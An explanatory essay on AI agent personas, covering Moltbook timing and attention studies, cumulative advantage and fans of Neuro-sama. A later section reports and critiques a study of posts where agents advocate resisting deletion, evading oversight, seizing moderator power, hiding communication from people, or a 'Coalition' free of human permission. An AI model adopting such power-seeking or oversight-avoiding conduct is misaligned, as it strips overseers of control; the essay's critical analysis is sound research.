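An OpenClaw agent's character and habits come from a folder of text files. SOUL.md describes its personality, HEARTBEAT.md lists what it should do each time it wakes, and MEMORY.md carries notes from one session to the next. The default SOUL.md includes the lines "These files are your memory. Read them. Update them. They're how you persist." An agent with permission to edit SOUL.md can change its own personality. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares Moltbook agents to directed personas, because people write the files that set the agents' beliefs, tone and topics. But the owner does not write each post and may never read it.

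*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these files matter by running thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. All thirteen had the same HEARTBEAT.md. Each time they woke, they were to check their notifications, read the newest 25 posts, comment on three, upvote what they found interesting, follow agents they had upvoted several times, post if they had something to say, and save the time of the visit.

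Changing only the personality file had the largest effect. An agent whose file said to speak rarely averaged 9 words at a time, while one whose file made it an explainer averaged 261. When Wilson and colleagues kept the default personality and changed only the model, the averages ran from 92 to 216 words. They had only one agent in each condition, so some of the differences could be chance. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations, the model had more effect than the persona on how many comments a post attracted, so an operator may need the files to control what a persona writes and the model to control how others respond.

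Two of the thirteen agents lost their memory files after every session but kept posting. Under cautious operating rules, the agent without memory took part in 11 of Moltbook's communities, while a similar agent that kept its memory took part in 4. Under freer rules, the agent without memory took part in 5 and the one with memory in 8. Memory loss did not change behaviour in one consistent direction, though a week is too short to show whether other users would notice that an agent had forgotten them.

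Moltbook supplied some of the instructions itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how agents regularly fetched a checklist from the site's server and carried it out. Around 1 March, Moltbook redesigned this checklist and told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616, a drop of 48%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, and something else may have affected posting in those days, but it would be hard to explain so large a drop by owners all rewriting their own files at once. An owner who wants a persona to keep behaving the same way therefore depends on the platform not changing its instructions.

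### Li's timing study

Moltbook became famous in its first days because agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Li used OpenClaw's schedule to investigate how much of this came from people telling their agents what to post. At the time, agents had instructions to check the site every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner stepping in at odd moments should make them uneven.

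Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.63, and the coefficient is about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 2, 20 and 1 hours have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 7.5, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

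Of the 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which Li took as the minimum for a stable score. Comments did not count, because agents often comment in reaction to others.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's group | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
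| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Of the agents that posted often enough to classify, Li treats the two regular groups (15.3%) as leaning autonomous and the two irregular groups (54.8%) as human-influenced. The other 82% of agents posted too rarely, so the often-quoted human-influenced majority applies only to the busier accounts.

Li used a shutdown to check the classification. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's count. When it came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Of 629 agents that Li had classified as autonomous in the first part of the study, up to 5 February, 474 (75.4%) posted nothing in the remaining days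 to 10 February. Li suggests that many were experiments that their owners had abandoned.

Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each, but could classify only four of these agents. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts, and the anti-human manifestos began with one in the mixed group. None of the four was clearly regular, but if 15.3% of authors are regular, four picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

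Li also cites the fact that these themes became rarer after the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Consciousness talk fell by a factor of 2.5. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instruction file, fell by a factor of 3.9. A theme could evidently fade after the restart even if it hadn't depended on people's prompting, so the declines are weak evidence about who started these themes.

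### Problems with the timing test

The paper gives two base rates for irregular timing. The comparison with the early returners uses 36.9%, but the table of authors gives 54.8%. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version, which covered ten days. The early returners still look unusually irregular compared with the 54.8% rate, but the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.

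The dates are inconsistent too. In the methods section, Li says the shutdown began at 17:35 on 31 January and the platform restarted at 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours later. In the introduction, Li says the platform went offline on 1 February, which would make the gap almost exactly 44 hours, so the January date is probably the mistake. Even with the later date, Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when nobody should have been able to comment. Li acknowledges producing the study in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

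It isn't clear from the paper which type of agent came back first. Li says that irregular agents did, because people were reconnecting them by hand. Elsewhere, Li attributes the high share of regular agents between 3 and 6 February (47.9%) to scheduled agents needing no reconnection and so resuming before the human operators did. Irregular agents could have led in the first six hours and regular ones caught up over the next three days, but the two explanations can't both be right. If Moltbook reset every token, a person had to reconnect each returning agent, whatever its schedule. The order of return would then indicate which owners were paying attention, but an attentive owner may still leave the posting to the software.

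The shutdown may also have distorted the scores it was supposed to validate. Any agent that posted both before and after it has one very long gap in its record. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the long one. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole two weeks would have about 73 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap. Its coefficient would be about 1.02, so Li's method would classify a fully automatic agent as human-influenced. If the long gap were 68 hours, the coefficient would be about 1.6.

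If Li included the long gap from the shutdown, returning agents would tend to look irregular simply because they had returned. The regular group would then be made up largely of agents that had posted only before the shutdown or only after it. Many of those would be short-lived, which could account for part of the 75.4% loss. The gap can't explain all of the irregularity, since only 9.2% of authors were regular in the days just before the shutdown.

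Irregular timing also has causes other than human involvement. If a scheduled agent posts at random with probability *p* each time it checks the site, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of about 0.71, which puts it in the mixed group. It must post at more than three checks in four to fall below 0.5. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found, in archived copies of Moltbook's instructions, that the site changed its recommended interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Any agent that adopted the new schedule would have a run of long gaps followed by a run of short ones, which would raise its coefficient.

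Wilson and colleagues' scheduled agents ran unevenly. A timer was meant to start a session for each agent every 20 minutes, or 504 times a week, but each ran only about 400 sessions. Server limits and Moltbook's rate limits interrupted them, and the researchers sometimes restarted sessions by hand at a different frequency. Agents also had to solve a small arithmetic puzzle before a post became visible, so posts with failed puzzles are missing from the public record. People did not choose any of the individual posts. Scoring agents like these would test Li's method much better than the shutdown did, because their operators know exactly when they intervened.

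Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently. Li concedes that an operator could schedule prompts at even intervals, and an owner can write a manifesto into SOUL.md once and let a timer trigger the posts. Li's regular authors also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, too often for a four-hour schedule to explain, since an agent that posts once per check would manage only six. Some of them may have switched to the 30-minute schedule, and others may have been simple scripts.

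Li compared the timing of posts with two other kinds of evidence. Timing had no significant association with promotional language, signs of a completed task and forced talk about being an AI (P = 0.20), or with the characteristics of the owners' X accounts (P = 0.42). Li reads this as a sign that the three measures capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertising or prompt philosophical posts by hand. But the results would also look like this if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement, and Li had no agents whose true status was known.

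Later work has not settled the question, and some of it counts against treating irregular accounts as human-run. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active in early March and found that 99 posted and commented irregularly. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than a person can type. These agents worked in bursts separated by idle periods, as a script does when it handles many posts at once. The researchers counted comments as well as posts and called anything above 0.7 irregular, so their figures can't be compared directly with Li's groups, but they do show that very uneven timing can come from software.

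*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) likewise treats the posting volumes as consistent with substantial automation, but it did not verify that the accounts were non-human. One author made 6,384 posts in 15 days. 10a Labs cites Li's estimate without testing it, and also found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. A person presumably launched these campaigns and a program did the posting, so neither of Li's labels fits them well.

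Li's study gives good reason to doubt that Moltbook's agents were only following a four-hour schedule, but it does not establish that people were prompting 54.8% of the busier ones. The ownership records are firmer evidence of human involvement, though they show only who could have intervened.

### How many agents lasted

Irregular agents disappeared too. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times between 27 January and 9 March. By the end, 92.7% of them had been silent for more than two days, though that is a short time and some may have posted again later. Li doesn't report a comparable figure for irregular agents, so the 75.4% figure can't show that autonomous agents were more likely to disappear than the rest.

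The largest group of stopped agents last appeared around 1 and 2 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues connect this with a wave of agents that joined during a burst of growth and did not stay active. The login reset probably contributed, since an agent whose owner never reconnected it would have stopped at about that time even if its computer, files and model all still worked. The old posts stayed on the site and made it look busier than it was.

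## How followers and attention concentrate on a few AI accounts

An operator can run a persona for months without gaining any readers. On Moltbook, 45.8% of posts received no votes or comments, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, while a few accounts received most of the votes. This is probably due in part to cumulative advantage, in which accounts that already have attention receive more of the new attention. More readers see a popular account's posts and can share them, and a large follower count also looks like a recommendation.

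### A simple model

Suppose newcomers join a platform one at a time and each follows exactly one account. In the simplest model of cumulative advantage, the probability that a newcomer follows account *i* is

*pᵢ* = *fᵢ* / *F*

where *fᵢ* is the number of followers that account *i* has at that moment and *F* is the total for all accounts.

If two accounts have 100 and 10 followers, the first newcomer follows the larger one with probability 100/110, or about 91%. After 110 newcomers, the accounts will have 200 and 20 followers on average. Both have grown at the same rate, so the larger account still has about 91% of the followers. But the gap between them has doubled from 90 to 180, so someone who watched only the raw numbers might think the leader was pulling away.

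Actual results vary around these averages, and the smaller account would usually end up with between 16 and 24 followers. Luck matters much more when both accounts are tiny. If each starts with one follower, the first newcomer puts one account ahead by 2 to 1, and the second newcomer follows the leader with probability 2/3. After 98 newcomers, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. About half the time, one account has at least three quarters of the followers, even though nothing distinguished the two at the start. Later follows barely change the odds, so early luck tends to last. A boost therefore helps most when an account is small, and Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen followed it.

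### What ranking and chance add

The simple model keeps shares constant on average, but a ranking algorithm can make them diverge. If a platform lists accounts by popularity and most readers look only at the top, the leader gets more than its proportional share of newcomers. Suppose an account's chance of gaining each newcomer is proportional to the square of its follower count. An account with 100 followers then has a 99% chance (10,000/10,100) of gaining the first newcomer over an account with 10. After 110 newcomers, the two have about 209 and 11 followers, and the leader's share has risen from 91% to 95%. A feed that shows the newest posts first has the opposite effect, because it gives an unknown account's posts the same position as a famous account's.

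Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, separated these effects for human audiences. People chose among the same 48 unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets. In markets that showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, success was more unequal and harder to predict. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 13 language models in place of people. Each simulated listener saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the researchers ran one market without counts, eight that showed counts with the songs in random order, and eight that showed counts and ranked the songs by them.

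Showing the counts made a song's success vary more between markets for all 13 models, and ranking the list increased this variation for 12 of them. In the ranked markets, the choices of the first 30 of 720 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the market without counts did, for every model. In 15 of the 16 human markets, later choices matched the songs' underlying appeal better than earlier ones had, but the models showed no such improvement on average in the ranked markets.

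Hashemi and colleagues' experiment compares models with each other more reliably than with people, because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music and chose under different rules from the human participants. The more capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 diverged from its independent choices about as much as people did in the ranked markets. Later models may follow the crowd even less, though the experiment included no persuasion or rewards for conforming. The experiment tested songs rather than accounts, but it gives a reason to expect that an audience of AI agents could make a persona prominent mostly because it appeared early.

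### How unequal Moltbook was

Researchers usually measure this kind of concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has everything. It equals the average difference between two accounts picked at random (allowing the same one twice), divided by twice the mean. If five accounts have 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 upvotes, the average difference is 3.04 and the mean is 2, so the coefficient is 0.76.

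*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the first twelve days and measures posts, comments and upvotes separately. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days, and their paper gives two values for some coefficients.

| What the researchers counted | Period in 2026 | Gini coefficient | Source |
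|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments by 6,159 agents | 27–31 January | 0.839 | Holtz |
| Posts, among 15,083 active accounts | 28 January–8 February | 0.601 | Price and colleagues |
| Comments, same accounts | 28 January–8 February | 0.926 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes received, same accounts | 28 January–8 February | 0.992 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes received per agent | 27 January–9 March | 0.901 or 0.931 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
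| Karma per agent | 27 January–9 March | 0.935 or 0.966 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

Upvotes are similarly concentrated when counted by post instead of by author, with a coefficient of 0.979 in a crawl of 98,353 posts from the first days. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) puts the coefficient for activity at 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. Part of that difference arises because 63% of Reddit users wrote only once, against 42% of Moltbook's agents, and users who each write one post count as perfectly equal. A few Moltbook agents also wrote far more than a person could.

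Writing a lot did not guarantee attention. In Price and colleagues' data, posts were spread fairly widely, while the top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. Replies were less concentrated than votes. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped 161,320 links among 17,417 agents on 2 February, each running from the replying agent to the one it answered. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of the incoming links, or about nine times as many per agent as the rest.

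The upvote figures are probably distorted. One post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 for every account they saw post or comment. Those votes must have come from accounts that did nothing else in public, or from software that voted repeatedly. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger collection, which covers the same days and another month, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. That collection has about 3.2 million upvotes over 40 days, while Price and colleagues' averages imply roughly 4.5 million in twelve days. Moltbook may have removed votes between the two crawls.

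When Price and colleagues excluded the 16 most upvoted accounts, the coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.837. The lower figure is a better estimate of ordinary inequality on the site. Attention was still very unequal, but the most extreme figures depend on a handful of accounts whose votes nobody has explained.

Posting was still concentrated in the spring. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* covers 19 April to 3 May, when 3,479 authors wrote 202,213 posts. The most active tenth of authors wrote 78.1% of them, and the median author wrote seven.

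### The advantage of arriving early

If cumulative advantage affected these accounts, those that arrived early should have done better. Price and colleagues divided the posting accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account, and the next three averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. A few accounts with very high totals inflate the first average, so the medians are more informative. They were 21 upvotes for the earliest group and 1 for the latest.

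Part of this gap exists because earlier accounts had more time to collect votes. An account that first posted on 30 January had about ten days before the data ended, while one that first posted on the afternoon of 8 February had half a day at most. That twentyfold difference in time is as large as the difference between the medians. The comparison is rough, because most accounts in the latest group had more than half a day and a post may get most of its votes in its first hours. Price and colleagues also note that early accounts may have had more skilled operators, help from the platform or less competition. They call the pattern consistent with cumulative advantage, and their data cannot support a stronger claim.

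A fairer test would compare posts of the same age, or give a few extra votes to randomly chosen accounts and see whether more votes follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a random-vote experiment on a human platform, in which a single upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on Moltbook.

### Followers and karma

Followers were concentrated too. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* that follower counts had a power-law distribution, in which the number of accounts with *k* followers is proportional to *k* raised to a negative power. If the power were −2, for example, accounts with 200 followers would be a quarter as common as accounts with 100. The simple model produces a power law when new accounts keep arriving, but other processes can produce one too, so the shape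 of the distribution is weak evidence of cumulative advantage.

Ting and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its follower count, compared with 0.25 between its number of posts and its follower count. They interpret the first figure as a sign that agents follow others with a proven record. But a correlation of 0.43 means karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in follower counts (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Karma and follower counts would also rise together if Moltbook showed some accounts more prominently, regardless of how reliable readers thought those accounts were. The sample was small, at 3,050 posts.

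Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001) across 108,490 profiles. A few extreme accounts may explain the disagreement, because they can strongly affect a standard correlation. The five agents with the most karma together held 551,000 points, about a sixth of the total, and averaged ten posts each. The leader had 235,000 karma and only four posts. Even if all four had matched the most upvoted post in the collection, they would have earned about 31,000. The rest must have come from comments, from votes that no longer appeared on the posts, or from the platform itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues favour the last explanation and call these accounts "externally allocated".

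Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the author's karma was still the best predictor of whether a post got a response. Follower count was second, and both ranked ahead of post length. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma drew a response 95.8% of the time. This pattern is consistent with cumulative advantage, but it is partly circular because upvotes on a post also add to its author's karma. To tell whether the karma or the response came first, the researchers would need each author's karma from before the post appeared.

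### Why the leaders did not last

Cumulative advantage should also keep the same accounts on top. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such accounts in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments made on Moltbook from its launch to 8 February. For each day, they mapped who commented on whom and gave every agent a PageRank score, which is higher for agents that receive comments from many others, especially from high-scoring ones. The top agents' share of total PageRank dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low. The researchers also identified at most nine dominant agents each day, and these varied from day to day.

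Some of this follows from the method. On 28 January the network had only 19 agents, so the top ten made up more than half of it. A week later it had 23,262, and the top ten's share would have fallen even if the newcomers had favoured them heavily. The count of dominant agents is not very informative either. The researchers ranked agents by score, found the largest gap between neighbours and counted the agents above it. When scores are very unequal, that gap is nearly always close to the top. The change in which agents were dominant is therefore the best evidence that influence did not settle on fixed accounts.

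Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only one attracted recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, and those recommendations did not agree with each other. Human forum users can usually name a few well-known members. But 30 of the 45 posts got no comments, in a period when 81% of posts received them, so the result may partly reflect agents ignoring the researchers' posts.

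At least one early leader remained visible. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post about the site's first weekend, names Dominus, Pith and Eudaemon_0 as agents that others already treated as influencers. Eudaemon_0 received the most comments of any agent in Li and colleagues' data and had the highest PageRank over Price and colleagues' twelve days. Dominus and Pith are not near the top of either list. The 4,462 comments Eudaemon_0 received were only 0.24% of all comments. Totals for a whole period also can't show whether an agent was still popular at the end of it.

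Attention can be extremely unequal every day without the same accounts staying on top. If 100 accounts share 1,000 comments a day, and one account gets 901 while the others get one each, the Gini coefficient for that day is 0.89. If a different account comes first each day, then after 100 days every account has exactly 1,000 comments and the coefficient for the whole period is 0. If the same account comes first every day, it is still 0.89. A single day's data would look the same in both cases. Most of the Moltbook studies measured totals or a single snapshot, so they show how unequal attention was but provide little evidence about whether any account kept it.

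Moltbook's design probably encouraged turnover. Agents following the checklist that Wilson and colleagues used looked for the newest posts, so much of their attention went to whoever had just posted, and a large following helped less. Most accounts also disappeared too quickly to build on a success. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last visible action was 2.48 minutes.

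The site's "hot" feed was meant to show popular recent posts, but Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that old posts did not rotate out of it, which left new ones with very little chance of being seen. The Decoder reported that some posts stayed at the top for more than 17 days. Agents that kept returning to the feed commented repeatedly on the same posts, which raised the comment counts without adding to the audience. Li and colleagues' data ended twelve days after launch, too early to capture a 17-day run. After that, an account could have gained a lasting advantage from one old post, even if readers had no interest in its new ones.

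Follower counts can hide shifts in attention because they add up past decisions to follow, and agents that have stopped running don't unfollow anyone. A persona may keep its place in a ranking by followers long after commenters have moved to other accounts. The same would be true if its operator had bought the followers.

### Whether posts that seek influence do better

If a few accounts receive most of the attention, it matters what they use it for. PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* reports an early test of whether posts that seek influence over the platform do better than others. The group, which studies how AI systems might escape human control, used Google's Gemini model to check each of the 1,000 most upvoted posts for five kinds of behaviour: resisting deletion, avoiding oversight, seeking resources such as moderator rights or karma, changing the site's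 rules to give agents more authority, and hiding communication from people.

PropensityLabs reports that 65 authors, 0.52% of the total, had received 64% of all upvotes on the platform. These authors wrote the 93 posts that Gemini flagged, 55 of which were about changing the rules. The flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes and about twice as many comments as the unflagged ones. Their authors had about twice the karma and 1.6 times the followers of unflagged agents.

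The 64% figure is weak evidence because the group found these authors by looking at the most upvoted posts. Votes on Moltbook were so concentrated that many groups of authors chosen this way would have had a large share. If the factor of 1.5 compares averages, the 93 flagged posts had about 13% of the upvotes in the top 1,000 posts (93 × 1.5 = 139.5, out of 1,046.5), and so at most about 13% of all upvotes. At least about four fifths of the authors' upvotes must then have gone to their other posts, which Gemini either passed or never saw.

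The comparison of karma and followers is more reasonable, but it seems to cover only popular authors. A group with 0.52% of the authors and 64% of the upvotes would average about 340 times as many upvotes per author as everyone else. Since karma comes largely from upvotes, a twofold difference suggests PropensityLabs compared the flagged authors with others in the top 1,000.

The sample also includes only successful posts. If 9.3% of all Moltbook posts sought influence in one of the five ways, the same share as in the top 1,000, such posts would be exactly as likely as any others to reach the top 1,000. If the true figure were 20%, they would be less likely to. PropensityLabs needed to have Gemini judge a random sample of ordinary posts as well. Without that, the test shows only that flagged posts did better than others among posts that had already succeeded.

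One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote about 21 of the flagged posts (23%). It presented itself as the leader of a "Coalition" of agents that would no longer need human permission. In Price and colleagues' data, 288 agents commented on its posts, while it commented on the posts of only 12. Its posts may have done well because of their message, an established following or a memorable character. Comparing its flagged posts with its unflagged ones would help to separate these explanations.

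*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* shows how much a single author can distort a result. In an initial analysis, posts about law and regulation seemed much more likely than others to contain strong claims about AI agents as a group (*p* = 0.0001). But one author had written 46% of those claims, and in a more careful analysis the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

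In the same paper, a second model reviewed 50 posts that the first had classed as strong claims and gave only 19 the same label, which is a reason for caution about using models as judges. PropensityLabs reports no such check on Gemini, and some of the examples it gives are doubtful. It describes lobster emojis as coordination signals, although the lobster was a running joke on the site and the emblem of the site's invented religion.

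### Who wrote the influence-seeking posts

After news spread that people could post on Moltbook as agents, PropensityLabs reexamined the same 1,000 posts in *Humans on Moltbook*, which estimates whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The estimate gives 70% of the weight to a language model's assessment and 30% to statistics such as variation in sentence length. It concludes that people probably wrote two thirds of the posts, including 54 of the 93 flagged ones. The first article's title, about power-seeking agents winning, therefore doesn't fit most of the posts it was based on.

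PropensityLabs still argues that AI was 1.43 times as likely to produce flagged content. In its data, Gemini flagged about 39 of 333 AI-written posts (11.7%) and 54 of 667 human-written ones (8.1%). The difference may come from one persona, Senator_Tommy, which the group considers most likely an AI. If all 21 or so of that account's flagged posts were counted as AI-written, removing them would leave 18 of about 312 (5.8%), below the human rate.

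The method may also be biased towards this result. PropensityLabs treats Senator_Tommy as an AI partly because the account used technical jargon and posted about whether it was real. A person writing about agents' independence would probably use the same vocabulary, so the test could mistake them for an AI. The group acknowledges that people may have pasted in AI-written text or told their agents to write such posts, and Li's timing study gives further reason to suspect human involvement.

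In the follow-up, PropensityLabs also estimates that AI wrote 52% of the comments on flagged posts and under 40% of those on other posts. If the classification is roughly right, agents were drawn to the flagged posts more than people were. This may be because many of those posts asked agents to join something. PropensityLabs checked whether agents that had seen such posts began to write similar ones, and found no sign of it in the first days.

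## Why people follow, support and trust an AI persona

Rankings and early luck help explain which personas people see, but not why someone comes back, sends money or believes what a persona posts. Much of the research on this starts from a 1956 article by the social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl, who asked why radio and television audiences felt they knew the hosts. They called the feeling "intimacy at a distance" and the relationship para-social.

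### How a one-sided tie forms

In Horton and Wohl's account, a host appears at regular times, so viewers can make the show part of their week. The host chats as if to one person and leaves pauses for the viewer's imagined reply. Over months, regular viewers build up a shared history with the host and learn jokes that newcomers don't understand. The host's character stays much the same, which makes the host dependable company. But the host doesn't know individual viewers, and they can change the relationship only by leaving it.

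An AI persona can do all of this and also answer large numbers of people individually, at any hour. For those who get an answer, the relationship is no longer entirely one-sided.

Few people get an answer from a popular persona, though. Neuro-sama is an AI character that streams on the live-video site Twitch. A pseudonymous British programmer called Vedal runs the channel. For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 550,628 chat messages from 20.6 hours of its broadcasts, about seven a second. If Neuro-sama answered one message every ten seconds, nearly 99 in 100 would go unanswered. Most viewers' relationship with the character is therefore still one-sided, but they constantly see it answer people like them, and it might answer them next.

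Viewers can improve their odds of being noticed by paying for messages that appear prominently on screen. The same broadcasts had 838 of these, or one every minute and a half. The researchers used an AI model to sort them, and in 85% the viewer was trying to steer the show with a question, an instruction or a suggestion. One viewer paid to ask what Neuro-sama remembered about them, and Neuro-sama began a new segment asking viewers for their birthdays. On the channels of two human streamers with similar shows, Filian and Camila, more than half of the paid messages were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done.

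People seem to pay Neuro-sama partly to get a turn in the conversation. Three channels are too few to show that the AI caused the difference, because viewers also learn from each streamer's habits what a paid message will get them.

### Neuro-sama and Vedal

Neuro-sama began in 2018 as a program that played the rhythm game osu!. Vedal relaunched it on 19 December 2022 with a language model, a synthetic voice and an anime girl avatar. Like @grok, it speaks without anyone approving each line, within limits its operator sets. If a filter catches a remark, the character says "filtered" instead. Vedal can turn the filters off.

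Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) reports that Neuro-sama doesn't run on ChatGPT and that Vedal built it independently, using the Unity game engine and the programming languages C# and Python. Those tools don't generate dialogue, and Vedal has declined on air to explain how the speech model works, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model is his own.

Twitch banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023 for hateful conduct, without specifying the offence. Most observers blamed the character's offensive remarks, which included denying the Holocaust. Vedal strengthened the filters and began choosing the character's training data by hand. The channel grew from almost 100,000 followers when the ban began to nearly 140,000 by 4 February, and the publicity may have helped.

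Vedal also performs on the channel, usually as a small turtle that sometimes sits on Neuro-sama's head, and Neuro-sama insults him. A fan quoted by Tubefilter said Vedal had to remove a metal-pipe sound effect because the character kept playing it, and that memory upgrades let it call him a mosquito for weeks. A running joke like that requires some kind of memory, which Vedal supplies, and viewers who also remember the joke. In "developer streams", he debugs the software in front of viewers and takes their suggestions, so they also see how the character changes.

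Early broadcasts mostly featured Neuro-sama alone, but viewers encouraged Vedal to appear more. Human streamers join as guests, and human musicians write and produce the character's songs. The audience therefore follows a group of mostly human performers, and the AI's appeal is hard to separate from theirs.

### What fans feel about the character

Ye and colleagues surveyed 334 fans of Neuro-sama and interviewed 12. Of the survey respondents, 96% had discovered Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations. When asked what first attracted them, 92% rated the fun of the community's interaction with the AI as important, and 90% rated the unpredictable atmosphere as important.

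Fans most often said that they went from casual to regular viewing because of special events or conversations about whether the character has real feelings (19% each). One such event was a birthday broadcast for Evil Neuro, a second AI character that Vedal presents as Neuro-sama's twin. Many viewers thought Evil Neuro's party was worse than her sister's, and some became committed fans out of sympathy. The fans call themselves the Swarm, after a storyline in which Neuro-sama proposed taking over the world with drones.

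The fans knew they were watching an AI. In the survey, 72% called Neuro-sama a technical project, while 70% also called it a virtual friend and 69% an "electronic daughter" in need of care. Hu and Freeman, of Clemson University, analysed 1,891 comments on the character's YouTube channel and found a similar mixture of views, with many viewers interpreting software updates as psychological growth.

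Ye and colleagues conclude that fans judge an AI character's authenticity by its consistency rather than by how human it is. One interviewee liked that Neuro-sama never breaks character, whereas a human performer always has a private self behind the avatar. Horton and Wohl had already treated constancy as part of a host's appeal, although Ye and colleagues present their finding as a reversal of older theory. The combination of a stable character with remarks that even the operator cannot predict seems newer.

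The survey can't show how common these feelings are. The researchers recruited through fan groups and raffled plush toys of the character, and more than half of the respondents watched almost daily, so it is not surprising that 99% were fond of Neuro-sama. In IDEO's *Augmented lookism*, which samples YouTube comments on several virtual performers, only about 4% of the comments on Neuro-sama contained affectionate words such as "love" or "cute", while 17.5% referred to the character being an AI. Counting words is a crude way to measure affection, since a fan can show it with a joke or an insult, but the typical commenter was evidently less devoted than the typical survey respondent.

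The researchers also asked only Neuro-sama's fans about affection, so the results can't show whether fans' ties to the AI are stronger or weaker than fans' ties to human streamers.

### A wave of gifts and its decay

Following a Twitch channel is free, but subscribing costs money. A subscription usually lasts a month, and viewers can buy them for each other. In December 2025, Vedal's channel had about 7,500 active subscriptions. By 2 January 2026 it had an estimated 162,459, more than any other channel at the time, according to Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. About 158,000 were gifts. Tubefilter links a total of just over 160,000 to a burst of gifts on 5 January, so the exact date is uncertain.

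If these estimates are right, only about 4,500 subscriptions were not gifts, fewer than the 7,500 the channel had before the surge. The 162,459 figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people decided to pay for Neuro-sama, because one viewer can buy many gifts. Spilled doesn't give the number of donors, but if the average donor bought 50, about 3,200 people would have bought all the gifts, or roughly 0.3% of the channel's million or so followers.

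The gifts came during a "subathon", a broadcast that viewers extend by paying. Each gift therefore extended the show for everyone and let the donor take part in a public attempt at a record. On 23 December, the channel gained about 119,000 subscriptions in around two and a half hours. Camila, one of the human streamers in Ye and colleagues' comparison, urged viewers on during a later wave of gifts while Vedal was away, and promised to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama. In a similar event a year earlier, the makers of the video game Valorant had added one free subscription for every five that a viewer bought, supplying over 18,000 of the roughly 85,000 subscriptions.

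TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* interprets the gifts as a way to join in a spectacle and argues that donors did not mistake the AI for a person. This is a journalist's judgement, but it fits the survey, in which 81% of the fans who had paid said they wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% said they wanted to support Vedal and his work. By contrast, most of Truth Terminal's token donors hoped to profit from their gifts.

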